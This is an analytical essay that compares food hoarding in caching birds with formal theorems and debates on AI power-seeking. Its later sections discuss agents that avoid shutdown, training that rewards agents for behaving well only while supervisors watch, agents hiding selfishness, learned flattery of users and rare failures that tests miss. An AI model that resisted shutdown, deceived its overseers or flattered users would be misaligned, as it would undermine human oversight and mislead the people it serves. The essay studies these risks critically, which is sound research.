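Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, put the chance that a nutcracker or jay recovers one of its own caches at 50–99%. If the bird's chance of surviving and the food's chance of keeping are both 0.8, the storing inequality implies that a bird that finds half its caches should store only food that will be worth more than 3.1 times as much later, or more than 1.6 times as much if it finds 99% of them.

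The popular claim that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they bury doesn't show that they have poor memories. It can't be true of squirrels in general, since red squirrels in the Yukon keep their cones in larders and lose almost none to thieves. Even among squirrels that scatter their food, a nut may go unrecovered because it rotted, sprouted or was stolen, or because its owner died or had enough to eat. Theft alone could account for the whole loss. At 2% a day, the lowest rate in the range that Vander Wall and Jenkins reported, thieves would take 70% of a hoard in 60 days even if the squirrel remembered every nut.

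Storing nuts could still be worthwhile if 70% of them were lost. If that figure includes every cause of loss, burying a nut is worthwhile when its later value will be more than about 3.3 times what it is now, plus enough to make up for the effort of burying it.

It is unclear how much of their stored food tits recover over a whole winter. Sherry cites losses of 20% or more a day from marsh tits' caches, mostly to rodents at night. At that rate, half the seeds would be gone in about three days and 99.8% in four weeks, so a long memory would be little use. But Smulders, Douglas and colleagues report that tits remember caches for at least four to six weeks. Some stored food clearly lasts longer than that, because willow tits in midwinter had eaten seeds from plants that had been under snow since autumn. The marsh tits' losses can't be typical of everything tits hide.

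### Storing breakfast

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act to meet a need they don't currently feel. Raby and colleagues seemed to refute this by showing that scrub-jays stored more food in the room where breakfast had come late.

*Time in mind* reports that eight birds stored an average of 16.3 items in the hungry room and 5.4 in the other. Until the evening of the test, they had received only powdered food, which they couldn't cache, so storing food in the hungry room had never provided them with breakfast.

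In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but the food was different in each. They then stored in each room more of the food that had not been served there. A simple habit of storing food where they had been hungry would not obviously produce this result.

Other experiments separated present from future hunger by relying on the fact that a bird full of one food will still want another. Correia and colleagues, working with scrub-jays, and Cheke and Clayton, working with Eurasian jays, arranged for the birds to want different foods when they stored food and when they recovered it. Both teams reported that the jays stored more of the food they would want later, even when they had little desire for it at the time.

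Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the scrub-jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable, according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*. So the disagreement is partly about how to read the results, not only about what was in the birds' minds. Results from other animals are also mixed. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, squirrel monkeys passed a test of acting for a future need, while rats and rhesus macaques seem to have failed.

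### Can simpler learning explain it?

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* sets out two ways a jay could pass these tests without imagining the future. In one, a jay that finds something good in a cache may remember storing it there and become more likely to do the same again. This could explain the experiments on present and future hunger, in which the birds stored and recovered food several times, but not the breakfast experiments, in which they stored food only once.

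Alternatively, jays may tend to spread their food evenly, storing each kind wherever they have found the least of it. This would make sense as a way to keep one thief from taking all of one kind, and it does not require planning for the next day. It would explain the results of both breakfast experiments.

The researchers designed a test in which a bird that plans ahead and one that evens out its food should do opposite things. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation for nine days, and food appeared only every other day. The table shows the schedule for a bird that got food on odd-numbered days.

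| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the room | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Was there food? | yes, no, yes | no, yes, no | yes, no, yes |
| Next visit, if the pattern continues | day 10, no food | day 11, food | day 12, no food |
| Planner | stores food | stores little | stores food, if it looks three days ahead |
| Bird that evens out its food | stores less | stores more | stores less |

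Six jays took the test, three of them on this schedule. One stored 8, 7 and 7 items in the three rooms, another 9, 8 and 8, and the third 3, 2 and 2. Each bird put one extra item in room 1, the room a planner would favor, but a planner should have put much more there. Among the explanations the researchers compared, an even spread across the rooms had a probability of 72%, evening out 16% and planning 0.2%. In a version with two kinds of food, the birds also showed no sign of distinguishing between the rooms.

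This result is weak evidence for either side. With six birds tested once each, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The birds may also never have worked out the pattern, since their task was harder than the scrub-jays'. Each room changed from visit to visit, and the visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours.

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) used a procedure that had found evidence of planning in scrub-jays. The Canada jays did the opposite of the scrub-jays, storing food where it was usually available. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner suggest that six birds were too few. A small sample could explain why the experiment found no planning, but it explains a pattern in the opposite direction less well. Canada jays live on stored food all winter, so their way of storing it works even though they did not pass this test.

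Brea and colleagues also asked how much of the evidence a simple learner could reproduce. They built simulated jays with three components. One tracks hunger for each kind of food, and another links each hiding place to what the bird put there and how long ago. The third is a set of preferences for storing particular foods in particular places. A preference grows when the bird recovers good food from a place and shrinks when it finds the food missing or rotten. It also grows slowly whenever the bird is in that place and hungry for that food.

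This last rule could explain the result of the breakfast experiment. A simulated jay that spends hungry mornings in one room becomes more inclined to store food there, so on the test evening it stocks that room without anticipating the next morning.

The model can also account for subtler behaviour. In one experiment, jays stored peanuts and crickets in a new tray on each of three days. They got the first two trays back three days after filling each, and the crickets had decayed. The jays then searched less for crickets than for peanuts in the third tray, although they had not yet found any decayed crickets there. In the simulation, finding a decayed cricket makes the bird less interested in any cricket of that age, wherever it is stored.

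Brea and colleagues ran the model on 28 published experiments, and a planning version, which replays past events to predict what will happen next, did no better. Nicola Clayton, who worked on the original scrub-jay experiments, is an author of both this model and the Eurasian jay test, so the doubts don't come only from outside critics.

That doesn't prove that jays never plan. The researchers adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, and using one group of settings for all 28 couldn't capture how much the results varied. Even with separate settings, simulations with as many birds as the real experiments reproduced only 48–55% of the main statistical results. Simulations with ten times as many birds reproduced 85–90%. If the model is right, about half of these experiments would fail if repeated with the same number of birds, so a single failed replication is weak evidence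 against the original finding.

The simulated jays use model-free reinforcement learning, so experience changes their policy directly and they never predict an action's consequences before taking it. Someone who saw only where they stored their food could reasonably think they were planning.

### Storing without a plan

The urge to store food persists even when a planner would stop storing it. The chickadees without a hippocampus kept hiding seeds, though they could find them again only by luck. The experiments that Brea and colleagues simulated included stones among the items to cache, so the simulated jays needed a preference for caching something they could never eat.

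The season also affects the urge directly. O'Hagan and colleagues note that hoarding in the tit family peaks in autumn, sometimes with a smaller peak in early spring. It falls in winter, possibly because the birds then have nothing to spare. Vinken tested this explanation with more than 600 volunteers in Britain, the United States and Canada, who recorded how often birds at their garden feeders ate food or carried it off. Hoarding declined even though these birds had extra food all winter, only slightly later than in the wild. Either the feeders didn't provide enough to keep them hoarding or the urge itself weakens in winter. A bird that planned ahead might also store less as spring approached, so the decline alone can't show whether hoarding comes from a drive or from planning.

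Vinken's computer models show that a bird could manage its hoard over a winter day without any representation of the coming night. Each simulated bird decided whether to eat or hoard by a fixed rule based on how full its stomach was, how much fat it carried, or both. Birds that hoarded only when they had surplus food, and that responded to their own fat reserves, stored and retrieved food in much the same daily pattern as real ones. These models cover only food that a bird hides and eats within a short time. To build up an autumn hoard for January, a bird following such rules would also need some response to the season, such as chickadees' response to shortening days.

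## What do the theorems on power-seeking assume?

Unlike a simulated bird that can manage a hoard by following fixed rules without planning, the agents in the theorems on power-seeking take the best course of action for their goal, whatever it is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best known of these theorems. Some researchers had expected intelligent machines to seek power, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. The paper shows that in many environments the tendency follows from how the choices are laid out and doesn't require human-like instincts.

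### A fork with four endings

An agent stands at a fork. The left road leads to A, and the right road leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. All four are end states, where the agent stays for good. The goal assigns a reward to each state, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the end state with the highest reward.

Suppose we know nothing about the goal, and draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent should turn right in three cases out of four. If A is shutdown, the agent should avoid it under three-quarters of the possible goals, even though none of those goals is about survival.

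The rewards don't have to be independent for this to work. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The largest number falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" goals, they mean that it holds for at least half of the rearrangements of any set of rewards, leaving out ties. This count gives a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice.

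They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The average is over possible goals, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

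### Symmetry and patience

The proof depends on a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any goal that favours the left road into one that favours the right. Every left-favouring goal has a right-favouring counterpart, so left-favouring goals can't be the majority. This works because the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. Turner and colleagues point out that irregular chance events can prevent the two sides from matching in this way.

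Shutdown fits the pattern well, because an agent that has shut down can't reach any other state. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of different endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The discount factor matters because the extra options lie further away. If all rewards, including the junction's, are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that the agent should turn right is 0.5 + 0.25γ. When γ is 0, the agent compares only A with the junction, so the chance is 50%. It rises to 62.5% when γ is 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues have results for every discount factor, but these require the two sides to match more closely, including in timing. Their results that apply to many ordinary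 environments are for γ equal to 1.

A patient agent also has less reason to seek power early. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, the power of those states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. A patient agent has a γ close to 1, so it loses almost nothing by passing up an option it can return to later, much as an animal with a good background supply loses little by not storing food. The theorems are therefore most informative about choices the agent can't undo.

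Even then, the more powerful choice isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals. Going north lets the agent reach one more ending, but it is a longer way to the others.

Resources enter the theorems only where holding one would make more end states reachable. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they did not prove it. They also write that they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent would disempower others.

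### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that the agent's decisions are retargetable. If every goal setting that makes the agent choose from a set of outcomes X can be rearranged in n distinct ways that make it choose from another set, Y, then at least n times as many settings lead to Y as to X.

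In the Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. The same two-to-one ratio holds for a player that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random. It fails for a player that always chooses death, because changing that player's goal doesn't change its choice.

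Whether an agent's goal assigns value to actions or to outcomes makes a large difference. In a game where only one of five opening moves keeps the player alive, a goal that assigns value to the moves themselves has four times as many settings under which a fatal move is best as settings under which the safe move is best, whereas if the goal assigns value to where the player ends up, survival is best under most settings. Coal tits that hide bitter peanuts as readily as good ones seem closer to valuing the act of hiding food, so we can learn little about these birds from results about agents that value outcomes.

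Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. An early game-playing system could not learn to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* under any reward they considered, so switching between those rewards could not get it to a different room. A system that explores well can learn to fetch whatever its developers reward. This link between ability and retargetability is plausible, though they describe their extension from games to real-world agents as speculative.

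*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses a different gap. Developers choose rewards on purpose, so the goals of trained agents are not a random sample of all goals. But many goals would produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

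The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it never met in training. Rearranging the rewards of those states doesn't change how the agent behaved in training, so the counting argument applies again. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training. With three such states, that is 75%, the same share as in the fork example.

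A state counts towards n only if its discounted visits add up to more than one. With γ at 0.9, a state where the agent can stay put counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, and with γ at 0.99, within 459. The model also makes two assumptions that favour staying on. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the others repeatedly, and no reward can be negative. If some rewards could be negative, shutting down might be the best way to avoid further losses.

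The weakest assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with its training. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate compatible goals with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but a simple one closely related to its training. A goal drawn at random from the compatible set would assign arbitrary rewards to the new screens, and the agent did not behave as if it had such a goal.

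### Can we rank positions by power?

Tarsney allows the agent's goal to be any ranking of final outcomes, with rewards that add up step by step as a special case. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and maximises the expected value of the outcome. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries (lists of probabilities for the outcomes), and a position gives more power if it offers a wider range of them. He assumes that our ignorance about the goal is symmetric between outcomes, that we rule no goal out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The table gives his results for four precise definitions of "wider".

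| Position X gives more power than Y if | How often random goals favour X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More often than Y |
| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range, so X can improve on each in any direction | Always |
| The first condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as often as Y |
| The second condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | More often than Y |

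Survival roughly meets the first condition, because an agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power might meet the second, in which case any agent with preferences should accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney concedes that real choices seldom meet either condition, since most options close off some possibilities while opening others.

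He also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with a random goal is likely to prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

| | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
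|---|---|---|
| Agent content with any outcome but one | 100% chance of success | 83% |
| Agent content with only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please should want the power to rule out a disaster, while one that is hard to please should want the power to promote its favourite outcome. We can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is.

The difficulty shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty can do both things, so that position is better for almost every goal. Tarsney expects agents to make large sacrifices or take large risks to reach it if they would otherwise be weak, but less so if their prospects are already good. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and nobody can hope for total control, he thinks the theorems may predict little.

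An agent can also have power in this sense without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another proposed. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different outcomes and won't give way, as when two sunbirds each want the same flowers for themselves.

### Is power worth pursuing?

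In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Thorstad, distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue, but he emphasizes the downsides of pursuing it. For example, few people try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

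Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are sampled at random. He finds that rationality then favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to pursue survival, resources or self-improvement.

In the fork example, the right road has an advantage because the agent can later choose among B, C and D. Suppose instead that a lottery with equal chances picks one of the three. The same outcomes are possible, but the agent now compares A with the average of the other three. With uniformly distributed rewards, its chance of favouring the right road falls from 75% to 50%. Resources therefore have this advantage only when they give the agent more to choose from later.

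Tarsney's results are a partial reply, because they show that some gains in power are worthwhile even when an agent must give something up to get them. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be enough to worry about. That is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't support the claim that most goals favour acquiring resources.

Another common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. This answer seems too strong. If an agent burns more fuel getting fuel than it gains, it is worse off for any goal that fuel helps it achieve, and better technology could reduce that loss whatever the goal.

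### Would a trained agent's goals be random?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, listed five challenges to theorems of this kind, and in 2026 Thorstad raised three of them against Turner and colleagues. One is that proving agents would avoid shutdown doesn't show that they would want to disempower humanity, although avoiding shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop. An agent in a better position to achieve its goals might use that position to save whales. Turner and colleagues can correctly reply that they offered the claim about acquiring resources only as a conjecture, but that claim remains unproven.

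Thorstad also turns the counting argument around by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If the left road in the fork led to nine such states, the best reward would lie on the left in nine cases out of twelve, and most goals would favour counting sheep. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it undermines the method, because the theorem relies on goals that can assign each state a separate value.

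A defender could say that goals about the outside world treat all outcomes in Dreamland as equivalent but distinguish many of the things an agent could do with a factory or a bank account. That is probably true of most goals we would give an AI. But it is a substantive assumption about goals, so the result would no longer follow from ignorance alone.

The most serious objection is that counting the harmful rearrangements of a goal doesn't show how likely a harmful goal is. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two options gives a goal that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options gives many more harmful rearrangements. This doesn't mean Thorstad was likely to become a robber, because people's values aren't set by shuffling them during upbringing. Thorstad argues that training a capable AI need not set its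 values that way either.

Krakovna and Kramar provide the best formal reply, since training can't directly settle how an agent values situations it never encounters. But they too need something like a shuffle within those situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues instead that training could actively select for the dangerous goals. An agent with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. It would then earn high reward, which would reinforce its goals. This argument doesn't need the random draw, but it assumes that the agent already has broad goals and understands its supervisors. It is also a claim about what training might do, which a theorem about counting goals can't establish.

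### Putting a price on the wider choice

The theorems assume a fixed environment and compare different goals. Ecologists compare different environments using roughly the same measure of success, so each approach tests about half of Bostrom's thesis.

The hoarding models also differ from Turner and colleagues' framework in that every stored item has some harmful effect on fitness. In the framework, no state can be bad for every goal, because rearranging the rewards makes each state the best one under some goal. An agent can still lose time or options, but there is no penalty that applies under all goals.

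Such a price is easy to add to the fork. Suppose taking the right road reduces the agent's reward by c on every later step, as defending a territory uses energy every day. With n end states on the right and uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour the right road is

n/(n + 1) − c + c^(n+1)/(n + 1)

| Price per step (c) | 3 end states on the right | 9 end states | 99 end states |
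|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 40% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 16% | 24% |

If the wider choice leads to three end states, it stops being the better choice for most goals once taking it lowers the reward by about 0.25, a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible rewards. Adding end states raises that limit, but never above 0.5. The best of 99 draws is only modestly better than the best of three, so a wider choice can be better for an overwhelming majority of goals while adding little reward under each.

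The reversal also depends on how a goal distributes reward among the end states. Suppose one end state, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The right road is then best in three cases out of four, as long as the penalty for taking it is below 1. If instead one end state is worth nothing and the other three are worth 1, even a tiny penalty makes the left road best in three cases out of four, because A is worth 1 in those cases and the right road leads to nothing better. Both kinds of goal meet the theorems' symmetry condition, and the second resembles a satiable goal like the sunbird's.

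A one-time penalty matters much less to a patient agent than to an impatient one. With three end states, a single penalty for turning right reverses the majority when it reaches about 2.3 times the best possible reward for one step if γ is 0.9, and about 25 times if γ is 0.99. For a mouse with a 77.5% chance of surviving each month, the threshold is about 0.9 times the best possible reward for one month. As γ approaches 1, the threshold exceeds any fixed penalty, so the assumption that makes the theorems widely applicable also makes initial penalties negligible.

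The difference between the two approaches is clearest when one road is dangerous. Suppose A is now a safe, quiet life, and the right road has a probability p of ending in shutdown instead of at the junction. If goals are random, the reward for shutdown is drawn in the same way as for any other state, so the share of goals for which the right road is better falls only from 75% to 75% − 25% × p, and never below half. For an animal, death ends reproduction, so the comparable assumption is that every goal gives shutdown the lowest possible reward, 0. The share is then 75% × (1 − p), and the quiet life is better for most goals once p exceeds one in three. An agent that learned to regard shutdown as a disaster would have more reason to avoid a dangerous bid for power, but also more reason to resist anyone trying to switch it off.

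## Is natural selection a fair guide to how AI systems get their drives?

The theorems are based on counting possible goals, but they don't show which goals training is likely to produce. Several writers have looked to evolution for an answer because it shaped every animal that has drives. They disagree about how closely training resembles natural selection and whether competition between AI companies is a form of natural selection.

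### The argument from squirrels

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, describe how squirrels came to hide nuts. Squirrels with a slight instinct to do so were slightly more likely to survive the winter, and over time the instinct became a compulsion. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but that would take a brain that understood winter, eating and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter before they had such a brain, so selection produced the urge first.

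Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting an AI system's settings to improve its score, works like natural selection. It tends to reinforce whatever mechanism is easiest to reach and immediately useful, even if the developers never wanted it. In their main example, training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter that continues even when a user is at risk of psychosis.

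Animal behaviour supports this part of the argument. Coal tits hide bitter peanuts as readily as good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

The squirrel argument gives reason to expect unintended drives, but not drives for resources in particular. Flattery and hallucination (making up facts), the two faults that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, don't involve gathering anything. Squirrels have an urge to hoard because hoarding helped their ancestors. Great tits have no such urge, even though they face similar winters to willow tits, which do hoard. By the same reasoning, we should expect an AI system to acquire a drive to gather resources if gathering them raised its score in training.

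Natural selection gave squirrels an urge to store food partly because their ancestors had no concept of winter that a gene could connect to a motive. This reason applies less to language models, which have already learned a great deal about winter, food and what people want before their developers start training them on reward. That training could connect their behaviour to those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the training data are ambiguous, because helping users and getting users to say they were helped can earn the same score. This ambiguity is a good reason to worry that a system will learn the wrong goal, but it doesn't show which wrong goal the system would learn.

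### Climbing different hills

The two processes do have a mathematical similarity. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that, under some assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness. Suppose animals differ slightly in an inherited trait z, with variance v, and that W(z) is the fitness of an animal with that trait. One generation of selection then changes the average by about

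change in average z = v × W′(z)/W(z)

Gradient descent on a single setting θ, with score R(θ) and step size η, changes it by

change in θ = η × R′(θ)

In the lone-forager model of hoarding, the proportional change in fitness from storing one more item, W′/W, is 1/(h0 + h) − k, where h is the number of items stored, h0 is the background supply and k is the danger of storing each item. The standard values are 10,000 for h0 and 0.000025 for k. If birds store 10,000 items on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, selection raises the average by about 25 items in a generation. This increase shrinks to zero as the average approaches the best hoard size of 30,000.

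Natural selection and AI training both make gradual improvements on some measure, and the result depends on that measure. Natural selection increases fitness, while training increases a score that the developers choose, so the similarity in method doesn't imply that animals and AI systems will end up with similar drives.

### Does survival come before every score?

An animal that dies before breeding leaves no offspring, however well it foraged, and can add to its fitness only through help it gave its relatives. Nearly everything selection favours therefore depends on survival. Drexler (2026) argues in *The Resource Frame* that machine learning has no equivalent rule. Developers keep the settings, designs and training methods that lead to good task performance, and they don't score a system on its own persistence. Failed attempts still contribute because the algorithm uses them to adjust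 the same system, whereas an animal's death only removes its genes from the population.

This argument is strong for training on text prediction, where the system has nothing to survive. It is weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, which Drexler acknowledges can produce self-preserving behaviour. Suppose an agent earns one point for each of 100 steps, and a hazard will disable it at step 40 unless it takes a detour. An agent that ignores the hazard gets 40 points, so training will reinforce taking the detour and staying in operation, at least in that task.

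But developers could also award 100 points for stopping at step 40 when told to, and none for carrying on, so that training would reinforce stopping. Selection has no comparable way to favour animals that let themselves be killed, except where their deaths help relatives, as when social insects defend a hive. That almost all animals protect themselves is therefore weak evidence about what training must produce, because they all evolved under the same rule about death and developers can choose a different one.

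*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes another difference between natural selection and gradient descent. Evolution changes the genes that set up an animal's brain, and in most species everything the animal learns dies with it. If a human brain updated itself twice a second, it would make more than a billion updates in 20 years, while its genes would go through one round of selection. Gradient descent directly changes the system that acts, so it can correct an urge in each training situation where the urge lowers the score.

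Pope mainly argues against the idea that AI abilities will leap suddenly, as human abilities did, but the point matters for drives too. Training may be more like an animal's learning within its lifetime than like the evolution of its instincts. The rufous hummingbirds adjusted their territories through this kind of learning, but evolution had presumably made weight gain rewarding to them, whereas developers decide what to reward in an AI system. Training also cannot correct an urge in situations it never includes.

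### What comes in with human text

Language models also get some of their behaviour from human writing. Before reward training, they learn to predict huge amounts of text, much of it about people who save money, guard property, seek power and fear death. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. A model can likewise pick up people's learned habits from their writing, without generations of selection.

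Evolution can affect AI systems indirectly, because they are trained on text written by an evolved species. That text shows people acquiring resources, but it also contains rules about property, stories about greed and many examples of people sharing or being content with what they have. Models can learn both acquisitive and restrained behaviour from it in pretraining, and which they show may depend on the situation and on later training.

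Drexler argues that patterns learned this way are easier to modify than an organism's foundational drives. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested by experiment, because knowing where a pattern came from isn't enough to tell how easily it can be modified. Boudry, a philosopher who rejects the idea that today's models have selfish goals, concedes in an essay for the website Human Progress that a model playing a schemer can still do real damage. For example, an agent that empties someone's bank account does the same harm to that person even if it was only imitating a character.

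### Is competition between AI systems a kind of selection?

Even if training doesn't favour resource-seeking, competition after training might. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in fitness and inheritance. He expects that there will be many different systems, that companies and armed forces will adopt the most effective ones, and that developers will copy the successful designs.

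In Hendrycks's scenario, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The less restricted agents do better because they have all the others' options and a few more. Agents that gain power and protect themselves do better still, so those traits spread. Restraint is not what evolutionary game theory calls an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a few developers with less restrained agents could outcompete the rest.

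An extra option is useful only if using it is profitable. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. The company gains on average only if its chance of getting caught is below 10%. Hendrycks accounts for this by describing agents that take the risk when the fines are smaller than the profits. Whether competition favours such agents depends on the law and on how often people detect violations, much as the benefit of a territory depends on how many intruders the owner has to chase.

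This argument also uses the word "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. By that definition, a system could be selfish without acquiring anything or wanting to. Selection for this kind of selfishness could be dangerous, but it is not the same as selection for a drive to gather resources.

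### Are AI systems more like dogs than wolves?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, they inherit their differences, and breeders decide which ones reproduce. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that includes breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

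Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Current AI systems are domesticated by that test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But the result depends on what the breeders want, and most companies have little reason to want a product that takes resources for itself.

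However, a market can produce things that nobody in it wants. Boudry and Friederich reply with the history of aviation, where companies competed fiercely and flying became much safer. Customers avoided airlines with bad records, regulators set standards, and the settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. This shows that competition need not erode safety, but the example is most relevant to failures that buyers and regulators can see, such as crashes. An agent that quietly acquires more access than it needs may just look efficient.

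*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises a further objection by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Breeding animals for milk or fur doesn't make them harder to control, but breeding AI systems for intelligence might, because intelligence lets people control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape. But chess programs can only choose moves on a board, so they provide little evidence about systems that can send messages, write code and spend money.

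Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If an agent did something disastrous in one task out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of missing it, but a million real tasks would produce about ten disasters. Dog breeders also chose by outward behaviour for thousands of years, as Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?*, but a company may run the same faulty model in thousands of places at once, whereas a dangerous dog is only one animal.

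An intelligent agent might also recognise what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich rightly object that the agent would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But selection is only one possible source. An agent that plans might value its survival as a means to its other goals. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave this possibility, known as instrumental convergence, out of their paper, so their case for domestication is a good reply to Hendrycks but doesn't address Bostrom's argument.

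### Goals with conditions and time limits

Boudry challenges instrumental convergence in the Human Progress essay. He argues that evolved animals have lasting goals that apply in every situation, and that staying alive serves nearly all of them. Developers can instead give an AI system a goal that applies only while it is running and is always subject to further instructions. An agent with that goal gains nothing by preventing a shutdown, because the goal no longer applies once it stops running. Similarly, if the goal has a time limit, the agent gains nothing from resources that would arrive after the limit.

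The logic is sound, and it matches the case of the animal whose hoard will rot in four months. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists being switched off because its goal has no such condition. Most real chess programs don't represent the off switch, and Boudry notes that none will resist being switched off, even just before delivering checkmate.

Getting the condition into the system is difficult. Boudry describes goals that developers *should* encode, but developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals directly. The argument from squirrels is about the gap between the goals developers intend and the goals training produces. An agent given only short tasks may have learned a time-limited goal, or a lasting one that leads to the same behaviour over a short time. Boudry also suggests setting an agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. That should discourage resistance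 in the situations developers include and monitor, but Krakovna and Kramar's model shows why behaviour in training may not carry over to other situations.

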